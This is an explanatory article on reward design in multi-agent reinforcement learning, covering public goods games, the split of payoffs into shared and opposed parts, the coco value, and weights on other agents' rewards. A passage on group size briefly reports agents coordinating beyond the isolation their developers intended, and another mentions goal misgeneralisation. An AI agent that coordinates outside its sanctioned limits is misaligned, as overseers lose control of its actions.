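# Separating reward components so that learned objectives hold across cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive settings

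## How the same agents come to cooperate, compete or do both

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, share an environment and each learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Deciding what to reward is harder than it is for a program acting alone, because the behaviour that a reward produces in one agent depends on the other agents and on whether their interests align or conflict with its own. Two warehouse robots may share the goal of clearing a shelf and, an hour later, compete for the last free charging point. An objective that a robot learned in the first situation can make it behave badly in the second. One family of methods splits the reward into parts so that a designer can change only the part that no longer fits.

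### Agents, rewards and Markov games

In this field, an agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses an action, such as a program that steers a car or one that sets a price. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, usually a probability for each action in each situation. After every step, the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

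The standard model of several agents together is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 under the name "stochastic game" and Michael Littman brought into reinforcement learning in 1994. Sun and Shi (2025), in *LOD*, give the usual definition. There is a set of N agents and a set of states. At each step every agent i chooses an action at the same time as the others, and the choices together form a joint action **a**. A transition rule P(s′ | s, **a**) fixes how likely each next state s′ is, given the present state s and what everyone did. Agent i then receives its own reward Rᵢ(s, **a**). Its aim is the largest expected value of

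Rᵢ(now) + γ·Rᵢ(next step) + γ²·Rᵢ(the step after) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of one received now.

Every agent's reward depends on the joint action, so a policy can be best only against particular policies of the other agents. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own alone. The definition also leaves open how the agents' reward functions relate to one another, which is called the interaction type. In a cooperative game the rewards are identical or fully compatible, and in a competitive game they are opposed, so that one agent's gain is another's loss. Games between these two extremes are mixed-motive. Sun and Shi note that in games with allies and opponents, an agent may be collecting its own reward,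 helping an ally or holding an opponent back, and that agents weight these motives differently.

Most real interactions seem to involve mixed motives. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, argue that pure conflict is rare, partly on mathematical grounds. With three or more players, payoffs cannot all be opposed, because two players who both lose when the third gains share an interest. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that perfectly shared goals are uncommon too. Even in a market, the textbook case of competition, sellers who compete for customers share an interest in high prices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes a case study of algorithmic collusion among German petrol retailers.

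Dafoe and colleagues sorted citations by keyword and found that around 10–15% of multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. They acknowledge that keywords are a rough proxy, and the count is from 2020. Still, it fits the field's best-known successes up to then, which came in chess, Go, poker and StarCraft.

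### One game that can be any of the three

A small change to the public goods game can move it from one type to another. Each player holds some coins and decides whether to put them into a common pot or keep them. The pot is multiplied by a factor f, and the players split the result equally whether or not they contributed. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) uses an extended version in which f can take values outside the range that makes the game a dilemma. In the example below, players A and B have 4 coins each, and the table gives A's coins first, then B's.

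| | f = 0.5 | f = 1.5 | f = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | 14, 14 |
| A contributes, B keeps | 1, 5 | 3, 7 | 7, 11 |
| A keeps, B contributes | 5, 1 | 7, 3 | 11, 7 |
| Both keep | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

The pattern follows from the payoffs. When A contributes 4 coins, they become 4f coins in the pot, and each player receives 2f. The players' total therefore changes by 4f − 4, which is positive when f exceeds 1, but A's own holding changes by 2f − 4, which is positive only when f exceeds 2. Neither change depends on what B does.

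The game is a social dilemma when f is between 1 and 2. At f = 1.5, each player gets one more coin by keeping, whatever the other does (7 rather than 6, or 4 rather than 3), but if both keep, they end with 4 coins each instead of the 6 they could have had. The dilemma disappears at f = 3.5, where contributing earns each player 3 coins more than keeping, whatever the other does, and is also the best choice for the pair. At f = 0.5, contributing destroys coins and both players keep. No other outcome would make one of them better off without making the other worse off.

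Orzan and colleagues call the whole range of f below 1 "fully competitive", which is a little loose. At f = 0.5, both players still prefer 4 coins each to 2 coins each. Payoffs are strictly opposed only at f = 1, where every outcome adds up to 8 coins and a player can gain only what the other loses. Throughout the range below 1, the pair as a whole gains nothing from contributing.

### What moves a setting from one type to another

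In the game a single number does the work. Outside it, at least four things can change, and they call for different repairs.

The payoffs may change, most often through scarcity or prices. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined case of disaster relief. After an earthquake, AI agents acting for a humanitarian organisation, two national governments and a commercial logistics firm must deliver medical aid together, and they negotiate over airspace, routes and the allocation of supplies. All of them want the aid to arrive, but the humanitarian organisation wants it to go where need is greatest, each government would put its own citizens first, and the firm is concerned with its costs and contracts.

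How much these differences matter depends on the supplies. With plenty for everyone, the four agents have close to a common interest. With too little, every crate sent to one government's citizens is a crate withheld from the other's, although no agent's preferences have moved at all. Dafoe and colleagues point to the same pressure among real countries in the COVID-19 pandemic, when an agreement to share supplies was worth most and governments had most reason to break it. (Carichon and colleagues use the words differently from most of the field: they call a setting with one shared goal "collaborative" and a mixed-motive one "cooperative".)

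Changing an agent's partners can affect whether it cooperates or competes as much as changing its payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues report that self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles had trouble with assertive human drivers, who may assert themselves just by inching forward at a junction. A junction is mainly a coordination problem when all the vehicles are cautious machines, but with a driver who means to go first it is closer to the game of Chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield and both do worst if neither does.

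The number of partners also matters. In a four-player public goods game, each contributor gets back a quarter of their multiplied contribution, so a selfish player gains by contributing only when the multiplication factor f exceeds 4. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024) uses this threshold. At a factor of 3.5, two selfish players cooperate, but four face a dilemma. Agents can also gain partners that the designer did not plan for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 software agents began to communicate and coordinate their work, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

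Rules and contracts can also change whether the same agents cooperate or compete. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a car that needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. A second driver would make room, but only if the first can commit to moving on instead of staying in the lane. That commitment would make their interests compatible. Without it, the second driver closes the gap and both are worse off. In the public goods game at f = 1.5, keeping is worth one coin more than contributing, so an enforceable fine of two coins for keeping would lead selfish players to contribute, even with the same multiplication factor. Removing the fine would restore the dilemma, so an agent that has only ever operated under it may look public-spirited but stop contributing once the fine is gone.

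A change in information, unlike a change in the other three, can leave the payoffs as they were. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with two researchers who are each choosing a problem to work on. One, the specialist, prefers problem C whatever happens. The other, the flexible researcher, is equally happy with C or D as long as they work together. If both choose C, each gets 1. The flexible researcher also gets 1 if both choose D, but gets −0.1 for choosing C when the specialist chooses D, and 0 for choosing D when the specialist chooses C.

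Suppose the flexible researcher puts even odds on the specialist preferring C. Then C is worth 0.45 on average and D is worth 0.5, so he chooses D, she chooses C, and they miss the outcome that was best for both. Once he knows her preference, they can reach that outcome. An outside observer who saw only the first episode could wrongly conclude that the two have different aims.

Orzan and colleagues build this kind of doubt into the public goods game by showing each agent a noisy reading of f. A self-interested player who sees 1.7 when the true value is 2.4 will keep its coins, even though contributing would have earned it more. In their training experiments, this noise reduced cooperation.

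### Why an objective learned in one type can fail in another

A shift of type can be harmful because training may not produce the objective that the designer had in mind. Behaviour in a single type is compatible with several objectives. More generally, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) note in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* that the same observed action may come from a wish to help, to harm or to manipulate. In the public goods game, one can work out exactly how ambiguous behaviour is.

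An agent might be maximising its own coins, the two players' coins together, the other player's coins, or its lead over the other player. Contributing changes each of these by a fixed amount. The agent will contribute if that amount is positive for the quantity it maximises, and won't if it is negative.

| What the agent maximises | Change from contributing | f = 0.5 | f = 1.5 | f = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
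| Its own coins | 2f − 4 | keeps | keeps | contributes |
| Both players' coins together | 4f − 4 | keeps | contributes | contributes |
| The other player's coins | 2f | contributes | contributes | contributes |
| Its lead over the other player | −4 | keeps | keeps | keeps |

If a designer trains an agent only at f = 3.5 and it contributes every time, the designer can rule out that it wants to be ahead. The agent could still be an egoist, care about the pair or be self-sacrificing, since all three would contribute at that value. At f = 1.5, the egoist stops contributing. At f = 0.5, only the self-sacrificing agent still contributes, losing three coins to give the other player one.

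Training in the competitive range has the opposite limitation. At f = 0.5, the egoist, the agent that cares about the pair and the agent that wants to be ahead all keep their coins, so their behaviour doesn't show that their objectives differ. If a designer then moves them to f = 3.5, the agent that wants to be ahead turns down 3 extra coins to stay ahead.

Telling all four objectives apart takes all three columns of the table. Even then, an agent that contributes out of habit, with no interest in anybody's coins, behaves at every one of these values just like the agent that wants the other player to do well. This game has only two actions, perfect information and a list of four candidate objectives. Identifying the objective of a neural network trained in a rich environment is harder, because there is no such list and the network's behaviour is noisy. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation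 when a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what its designer intended.

The table shows that the objectives *can* diverge, but it gives no reason to expect that training will produce the wrong one. Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm and on how varied the training was.

### Three senses of "disentangled reward"

Several research groups have tried to build or recover rewards whose parts come apart cleanly, and they use the word "disentangled" for different things.

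*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines a learned reward as disentangled from the dynamics (the environment's transition rule) if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every transition rule in a given set.

Villin and Dimitrakakis use "disentangled" in a second sense, treating an agent's own reward and how much it cares about others as separate quantities.

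A third sense of disentangling a reward is splitting it into components that a designer can handle one by one. For example, Sun and Shi express the rewards of many agents as weighted mixtures of a few shared objectives.

The third sense is the broadest. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) applies it to a single player of Atari games, splitting the player's reward into pieces that can be collected independently of each other. *ODIN* (2024), which also involves only one agent, uses "reward disentanglement" as a heading for separating the quality of a language model's answer from its length, so that training does not reward long-windedness.

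The literature contains no single established method called reward disentanglement, and results for one sense of the term do not carry over to the others. The definition from the 2017 paper holds the true reward fixed while the environment varies. This helps somewhat when partners change, because from one agent's point of view the others' policies are part of how the environment responds to its actions. It does not help when the payoffs themselves change, because the true reward that the learned one was supposed to match is then different. For a colleague who turns into a rival, the separation that Villin and Dimitrakakis aim at seems closer to what is needed, because the agent's own goals can stay the same while the weight it gives the other agent changes.

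The designer first works out how much of the payoffs the agents share. The designer can then write an objective that gives the weight on other agents as an explicit number, and train on the components separately. Often nobody can write the reward down, so it has to be inferred from observed behaviour. The inferred reward must still hold when the environment changes, and it must separate the agent's own goals from its regard for others. The data will usually fit several candidate rewards, so the designer also needs a regulariser, which is a penalty or constraint that selects among them, and training incentives varied enough that the candidates lead to different behaviour. The designer then tests the agent in a type of interaction that it did not meet in training.

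## Finding which part of the payoffs is shared and which is opposed

Any two-player game is the sum of a game in which both players receive the same payoff and a zero-sum game, in which one player gains what the other loses. If the players' payoffs at some outcome are u₁ and u₂, the shared part is S = (u₁ + u₂)/2, which both players receive. The opposed part is D = (u₁ − u₂)/2, which player 1 gains and player 2 loses. So u₁ = S + D and u₂ = S − D. Each game has exactly one such split, as *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) notes, because those two equations determine S and D.

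### The split in the public goods game

Take the public goods game with two players, 4 coins each and multiplication factor f. Let a₁ be 1 if player 1 contributes and 0 if player 1 keeps the coins, and likewise a₂ for player 2. Then

u₁ = (2f − 4)a₁ + 2f·a₂ + 4
u₂ = (2f − 4)a₂ + 2f·a₁ + 4

The shared part is half the sum of the payoffs, S = 4 + 2k(f − 1), where k is the number of contributors. The opposed part is half the difference, D = 2(a₂ − a₁), which does not depend on f. Whether f is 0.5 or 3.5, the opposed part is zero when both players make the same choice and worth 2 coins to a lone defector. Changing f therefore changes the type of interaction only through the shared part.

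The next table shows how one player's contribution changes the shared and opposed parts of that player's payoff. The last column is the sum of the previous two.

| f | Change in shared part | Change in opposed part | Change in own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| 3.5 | +5 | −2 | +3 |

When f is between 1 and 2, the shared part favours contributing but the opposed part more strongly favours keeping, which makes the game a social dilemma. Above 2, the shared part is stronger. Below 1, both parts favour keeping, so there is no trade-off. The game that Orzan and colleagues call "fully competitive", at f = 0.5, is therefore not zero-sum.

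The table also shows why a single score for "how much is shared" would be a poor guide. Each contribution moves the shared part by exactly one coin at both f = 0.5 and f = 1.5, but in opposite directions. A score based on size alone would treat the two games as equal.

Changing f doesn't affect the opposed part in this game, but other changes to the payoffs can. Suppose f = 1.5 and an authority imposes a 2-coin fine on each player who keeps, removing those coins from the game. The fine changes both parts, so that contributing now adds 2 to the shared part and takes only 1 from the opposed part. If the authority instead gives the 2 coins to the other player, contributing still adds 1 to the shared part but no longer changes the opposed part. A selfish player gains one coin by contributing under either rule, so an observer could not tell from its behaviour which rule was in force.

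### The coco value and the payments it needs

Once a designer has the two parts, an obvious next step is to solve each with the method that suits it. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, build a solution for two-player games this way and call it the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. It gives the payoff each player should end up with if the two can sign a binding agreement and pay each other. To compute it:

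1. Find the outcome with the largest shared part, and credit both players with that amount.
2. Treat the opposed part as a zero-sum game in which each player tries to finish ahead. Find its minimax value v, which is half the lead that player 1 can guarantee on average whatever player 2 does.
3. Add v to player 1's amount and subtract it from player 2's.

Kalai and Kalai use two hot-dog sellers to illustrate how payoffs separate into a shared part and an opposed part. Each seller chooses between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they want 100. If both sellers pick the same place, they split its customers. One seller makes $1 on each hot dog and the other makes $2.

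| First seller, second seller | Profits ($) | Shared part | Opposed part (to the first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 20, 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Airport, beach | 40, 200 | 120 | −80 |
| Beach, airport | 100, 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Beach, beach | 50, 100 | 75 | −25 |

The shared part is largest, at 120, when the first seller goes to the airport and the second goes to the beach. In the opposed game, the first seller does better at the beach wherever the second goes, and the second's best reply is also the beach, so v = −25. The coco value is therefore 120 − 25 = 95 for the first seller and 120 + 25 = 145 for the second.

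The sellers can reach these figures only with a side payment. Under the best joint plan, the first seller makes $40. Without an agreement, both sellers would go to the beach and the first would make $50, so it has no reason to accept the plan unless the second seller pays it more than $10. The coco value sets the payment at $55, which leaves the sellers with $95 and $145, each $45 more than they would make without a deal.

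In the public goods game at f = 1.5, the coco value is 6 coins each. Neither player has to pay the other, because each gets 6 when both contribute. The agreement to contribute still has to be binding, since either player could gain a coin by keeping their coins. Kalai and Kalai assume that players can transfer money at a one-to-one rate and that a dollar is worth the same to each of them at every level of wealth. Under these assumptions, they prove that the coco value is the only rule that meets six conditions, including that the players obtain the largest total available and that losing an option never raises a player's value.

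The players' information can change both the shared and the opposed parts of the payoffs. In a second version of the example, beach demand is 200 on sunny days and zero on cloudy ones, each equally likely, so average demand is unchanged. Only the first seller knows the weather. The best shared payoff rises from 120 to 130, because the sellers can pool their knowledge and leave the higher-margin seller at the airport when the beach is empty. The first seller's disadvantage in the opposed game shrinks from 25 to 15, because only that seller can respond to the weather. The first seller's coco value rises by 20, to 115, and the second seller's stays at 145.

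Hot-dog sellers meet once in this model. Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013), in *Coco-Q*, carry the coco value over to Markov games. Their algorithm is a variant of Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a running estimate, the Q-value, of the total discounted reward that follows each action in each state. With two players, there is a Q-value for each player and each joint action, so the Q-values in any one state form an ordinary payoff table. After each step, Coco-Q moves the estimate for the joint action just taken towards

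reward received + γ × (coco value of the next state's table).

If a step led to the sellers' first game and γ were 0.9, the discounted future value would be 85.5 for the first seller and 130.5 for the second.

Adding and subtracting the two players' update rules shows that half the sum of their Q-values follows the ordinary single-agent rule, with the shared reward and the best joint action at every state. Half the difference follows the rule for a zero-sum game, with the opposed reward. Coco-Q therefore amounts to two learners that never interfere with each other, whose results are recombined at the end to give the payoffs. It is also guaranteed to converge, which is harder to prove when agents simply look for an equilibrium. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) uses a Nash equilibrium of the next state's table where Coco-Q uses the coco value. A table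 has only one coco value but may have several Nash equilibria with different payoffs. The paper can prove convergence only if the tables that arise during learning satisfy certain restrictions. Tables in both of its test environments violated these restrictions, although learning still converged consistently in one of them.

Coco-Q requires side payments, just as the one-shot game does. Its value estimate for an action includes transfers that the players will make in later states, so if they can't pay each other, the estimates are based on a settlement that never takes place. A designer who trains both agents could make the transfers through the agents' reward signals. If the agents have different owners, the transfers must be in something both owners value, and someone must enforce the deal.

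### What equilibrium analysis sets aside

Game theorists also decompose games in another way, which can seem to give the opposite answer. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) represent each outcome as a point and draw a line between any two outcomes that differ in only one player's action. They add an arrow to each line, pointing to the outcome that player prefers and labelled with how much the player gains by switching to it. They then separate the game into three components.

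- The potential component holds the arrows that all lead uphill on one common landscape. If a game has no harmonic component, selfish players behave as though they were all maximising the same function, called the potential, and at least one Nash equilibrium involves no randomising.
- The harmonic component holds the arrows that go round in circles. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so whoever is losing always wants to switch. Choosing every action with equal probability is always an equilibrium of a harmonic game.
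- The non-strategic component leaves no arrows at all. It is the part of each player's payoff that depends only on what the others do.

In the public goods game, each player i's own action enters uᵢ only through (2f − 4)aᵢ. The potential is therefore (2f − 4)k, up to a constant, and the harmonic component is zero at every value of f, including f = 1, where the payoffs are strictly opposed. Best responses do not form a cycle because each player's best action is the same whatever the other does.

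The remaining term, 2f·a₂, is everything that player 2's contribution does for player 1. It falls in the non-strategic component. Equilibrium analysis sets it aside, correctly, because player 1 can't affect it. But it is also what makes the game a dilemma. At f = 1.5, delete that term from u₁ and the matching one from u₂, and each player has 4 coins minus 1 for contributing. Both still keep, and now no outcome is better for either of them. Candogan and colleagues prove a general version of this: for any game, one can change the non-strategic component alone so that the equilibria without randomising are exactly the outcomes that can't be improved for one player without hurting another. (If the original game has no such equilibrium, the statement has little practical content.)

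A designer can use the potential component to work out where selfish players will end up, and often how they will get there, since several simple learning rules are known to converge in potential games. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) studies convergence using the same decomposition. The half-sum and half-difference show what the pair could gain together and who comes out ahead, which a designer needs to know to build an agent that takes others into account. As soon as player 1 gives some weight to player 2's coins, the 2f·a₁ term in player 2's payoff becomes a reason for player 1 to act. A designer who had removed that term as "irrelevant" to simplify the payoff table would have lost that reason.

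### Where the split misleads

The first difficulty is that the split depends on the units of each player's payoff. Suppose two robots each score 1 if they choose the same door and 0 if they don't. Their payoffs are identical, so the opposed part is zero. Doubling the second robot's score gives neither robot a reason to choose differently, and the equilibria stay the same. But at every matching outcome the shared part is now 1.5 and the opposed part is −0.5 for the first robot, so there appears to be a conflict even though both robots still prefer the same outcomes. Rescaling can also make a strictly opposed game appear to have a shared interest. In the public goods game at f = 1, for example, the payoffs no longer add up to a constant if player 2's coins count double.

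The potential and harmonic components also have this problem. The doubled door game is no longer an exact potential game and acquires a harmonic component. *Decomposition of games* (2019) addresses the wider issue that transforming a game and then decomposing it can give a different result from decomposing it first. It concludes that keeping the two steps consistent requires a whole class of decompositions.

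When payoffs are in money, the currency provides a common scale. Otherwise, someone has to decide how many of one agent's points equal one of another's. The equilibrium play of selfish agents can't settle this, because it is the same whichever scale is chosen. Engineers can also make this decision by accident, because they often rescale each agent's reward separately to keep learning stable. This changes the split between shared and opposed payoffs if they compute it after rescaling.

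In games with three players, treating the average payoff as the shared part can hide interests that only two of them share. The average is constant in a zero-sum game, but two players can still both gain at the third's expense. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games with two actions per player and a fixed total payoff. In each game they fixed one player's policy, trying eleven probabilities of its first action, and checked whether the other two then faced a social dilemma between themselves. In 54% of the games, at least one of the fixed policies produced such a dilemma.

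The three-player game Matching shows how learners can miss a shared interest. Each player chooses heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get ½ each. If all three choose alike, each gets ⅓. Suppose player 3 always chooses heads. Players 1 and 2 would do best to choose tails together, for ½ each, but either of them choosing tails alone would get nothing. When Hughes and colleagues simulated gradient-based learning, both players settled on heads, for ⅓ each, unless they had started at the best solution.

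Hughes and colleagues found the same failure in a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips and on every turn must give one away or discard it. Whoever ends with the most chips wins a prize of 1, which is split if there is a tie. Two players who swapped chips would get ½ each and leave the third with nothing. Three independent learners instead discarded all their chips and drew, getting ⅓ each. When the researchers replaced one learner with a program that copied the first learner's gifts, the first learner learned to give. Binding contracts also led to cooperation. When only two of the agents could sign them, those two consistently shared the prize and shut out the third. When all three could sign, they competed with one another for partners.

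These are small games, and the 54% depends on how the researchers sampled them, but the existence of such games is enough to rule out the average payoff as a test for common interest. With three or more agents, a designer has to compute the split for each pair or larger group under particular policies of everyone outside the group, because those policies help determine whether the group has anything to gain. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the coco approach in this direction. It sets every possible coalition against everyone else in a zero-sum game over the difference between their total payoffs, and derives each player's value from the results. The number of coalitions doubles with every added player, so the amount of computation grows quickly, and the method still relies on side payments.

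In long games, the same two agents can have opposed interests in one state and common interests in the next, and the immediate reward may not show which. For example, suppose two warehouse robots reach the last free charger. Whichever charges scores 1 and the other scores −1, so their immediate rewards are strictly opposed. But robot A's battery is nearly flat, and if A charges now, the two can clear a shelf on the next step for 10 points each. If B charges, A stalls and they score nothing more. With γ = 0.9, both robots get a higher discounted return if A charges (10 for A and 8 for B) than if B charges (−1 for A and 1 for B).

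A designer who split the immediate rewards would classify this state as competitive and could well train B to race for the charger. Splitting the Q-values classifies it correctly, but Q-values depend on what the agents will do later. If A wandered off after charging, the 10 points would never arrive and the conflict over the charger would be real. A state's interaction type therefore depends on the rewards, the transition rule and the policies, and it can change during training while the reward function stays fixed.

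### What to record before choosing an objective

The first step is to write down what one point of reward means to each agent, whether anyone has rescaled the rewards, and whether the agents can transfer anything of value to one another. If they can't, the coco value is still a useful benchmark for what an arbitrator might recommend, but it shouldn't be a training target.

The next step is to find the effect of each action on the agent that takes it and, separately, on every other agent. In the public goods game these effects are 2f − 4 and 2f, which are enough to recover both the shared and opposed parts of the payoffs. A table of selfish incentives would omit the effect on others. It is worth recording both effects across the whole range of conditions the agents may meet, and noting where either effect changes sign (f = 2 in the public goods game) or where the shared and opposed parts begin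 to favour different actions (f = 1).

If there are more than two agents, the designer should record which groups could gain at the others' expense and what behaviour by outsiders makes this possible. If the game runs over many steps, the designer should record the states in which interests diverge and the policies assumed when estimating the Q-values. Few real environments are small enough to check exhaustively, since ten agents with five actions each already have almost ten million joint actions in a single state. The designer will usually have to sample, and the most useful states to sample are probably those where a scarce resource is about to run out or a new partner has just arrived.

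## Writing an objective with an explicit weight on other agents

Once a designer knows what each action does to the agent that takes it and to everyone else, the simplest way to combine the two effects is to add them with a weight. Villin and Dimitrakakis write the reward of agent i in a group of n as

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' r)

where rᵢ is the agent's intrinsic reward, the part that concerns only its own ends, and λᵢ is its weight on others. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish. With a positive weight it will give up some of its own reward to help the others, and with a negative weight it will pay to hurt them.

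Two settings recover the extreme interaction types. If every agent has λ = −1, each one's reward is its own r minus the average of the others', and these rewards add up to zero across the group whatever happens. If every agent has λ = n − 1, the division cancels and all of them receive the group's total. With two players, the link to the shared part S and the opposed part D is exact:

R₁ = (1 + λ)S + (1 − λ)D

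Raising λ from −1 to 1 fades out the opposed part and brings in the shared part.

In the two-player public goods game with 4 coins each, contributing changes the agent's payoff by 2f − 4 and the other player's by 2f. The agent therefore contributes when 2f − 4 + 2fλ is positive, or equivalently when λ exceeds 2/f − 1. That threshold is 3 at f = 0.5 and 1/3 at f = 1.5. At f = 3.5 it is about −0.43, so only a fairly spiteful agent would keep its coins. With λ = 1 the agent maximises the pair's total payoff, so it contributes exactly when that benefits the pair. The objective can stay the same whether f is below, within or above the range that makes the game a dilemma.

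When f = 1, the payoffs are strictly opposed and an agent with λ = 1 is indifferent between its actions. The same is true in any two-player game with a fixed total payoff, so a chess program with λ = 1 would have no reason to prefer winning. Any weight below 1 restores the selfish ranking of outcomes in such a game, because the reward is then (1 − λ) times the agent's own payoff plus a constant. A designer whose agent must compete as well as cooperate might therefore choose a weight slightly below 1. At λ = 0.9, the agent contributes once f exceeds about 1.05, so it errs only when f is between 1 and about 1.05, where the mistake costs the pair at most about a fifth of a coin.

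The value λ = 1 is specific to the two-player game. With n players, the threshold for contributing is n/f − 1, so four players at f = 1.5 each need a λ above 5/3, and one with λ = 1 contributes only when f exceeds 2. The weight per partner, λ/(n − 1), carries over from pairs to larger groups, since it is 1 whenever the agents share everything.

### How much weight a game needs

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, turn the threshold into a measure of the game. They add α times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which some Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises has the highest possible total. To find it, they divide a player's gain from deviating from the best outcome by the group's loss. At f = 1.5, a player who deviates from mutual contribution gains 1 coin and the pair loses 2, so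 the level is 1/2. With α = 1/2, a player's objective is 1.5 times its own coins plus 0.5 times the other's, which is the same trade-off as λ = 1/3.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, start from the opposite end. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, and they look for the largest s that still resolves the dilemma. The three scales convert into one another:

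| Reward of agent i | Needed at f = 1.5, two players | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Own + λ/(n − 1) × sum of others' | λ above 1/3 | λ = n − 1 |
| Own + α × group total | α at least 1/2 | α without limit |
| s × own + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of others' | s below 3/4 | s = 1/n |

Some games have an infinite selfishness level. One is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and every extra unit lowers the price for all. At the output that is best for the firms together, a very small increase by one firm costs the group almost nothing and still brings that firm a real gain. The ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as the increase shrinks, so no weight short of full sharing removes the temptation completely. (The temptation that remains may be too small to matter in practice.)

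Willis and colleagues estimate the threshold in a Markov game by training agents, because they can't read it from a table. They start with selfish agents, increase sharing in steps, and find where the group's total reward is no longer statistically worse than the best they measured. In one of their games with seven agents, total reward averaged 295 when agents kept a third of their own reward and 540 when they kept 29%, and keeping less did not increase it further. The jump suggests that a fairly sharp threshold can still occur in a complex environment. However, the same agents went through all the steps in order, so part of the improvement may come from longer training.

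Their experiments also show the effect of group size. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left in a patch, and not at all once it is empty. Selfish agents in groups of two to four did well in all five training runs. With five to seven agents, the group's total reward collapsed, because each agent still kept every apple it picked while the lost regrowth was shared among more agents.

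A low selfishness level guarantees that some equilibrium is best for the group, but not that learners will cooperate. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, a hunter alone on the stag gets nothing, and a hare is always worth 3. Both hunting stag is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is zero. But a selfish hunter will hunt stag only if the probability that the other does too is above 3/4. With λ = 1 the threshold falls to 3/8, because the hunter also values keeping a stag-hunting partner from getting nothing.

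Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, found this effect in trained agents, including some that learned from raw pixels. Mixing the partners' rewards into a single learner's reward made good outcomes for the group more likely. It could also raise that learner's own long-run payoff, so an owner who controls only one agent may have a selfish reason to put a positive weight on its partners' rewards.

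### A weight compared with a bonus

A designer who wants contributions could also reward them directly. In the 4-coin game, a fixed bonus of 2 for contributing makes the agent's own change 2f − 2, which is positive exactly when f exceeds 1. As long as the stakes stay at 4 coins, the agent behaves at every f like one with λ = 1.

If each player instead holds 8 coins and f = 1.2, contributing changes the agent's own holding by −3.2 and the pair's total by +1.6. An agent with λ = 1 contributes, but an agent with the bonus of 2 keeps its coins, because its reward for contributing is still −1.2. The bonus can also make an agent contribute when doing so reduces the pair's total. With 2 coins each and f = 0.5, contributing loses the agent 1.5 coins and the pair 1, but the bonus raises the agent's reward to +0.5, so it contributes. A bonus of 2 was right for 4 coins because it happened to equal half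 the stake. The weighted objective contains no fixed bonus, since it takes the effect on the other player from the payoffs.

Learned bonuses can have the same weakness. *ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rewards an agent for being predictable. Each agent learns to predict its next observation, uses that prediction as a proxy for what its neighbours expect of it, and loses reward in proportion to the prediction's error. Predictable teammates can divide up a set of goals without communicating. Predictability is a disadvantage against an adversary, so *ELIGN* reverses the sign and rewards the agent for surprising its opponents.

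The choice of sign mattered in Keep-away, where two agents guard a landmark against two adversaries. Agents with no bonus scored 4.6 on average, agents rewarded for being predictable to teammates scored 3.0, and agents rewarded for surprising adversaries scored 19.5. The standard errors are between 3 and 5 points, so only the last score is clearly different from the others. In Physical Deception, where two agents hide a goal from one adversary, rewarding predictability to teammates gave the best average (101.7, against 92.2 for surprising the adversary). So knowing that a setting is competitive was not enough to choose the sign.

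ELIGN is meant to help agents learn when rewards are rare. A weight on other agents' rewards cannot do that, because a weighted sum of rare rewards is also rare. If a designer needs a bonus for this reason, it seems safer to treat it as a training aid, separate from the objective, and to check what the agent does once the bonus is removed.

### Fairness, target angles and teams

A weight on others' rewards ignores how evenly the rewards are spread. Inequity aversion adds this concern, following a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

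Uᵢ = rᵢ − e/(n − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − g/(n − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The sums run over the other agents j. The coefficient e penalises having less than others (disadvantageous inequity, or envy), and g penalises having more (advantageous inequity, or guilt).

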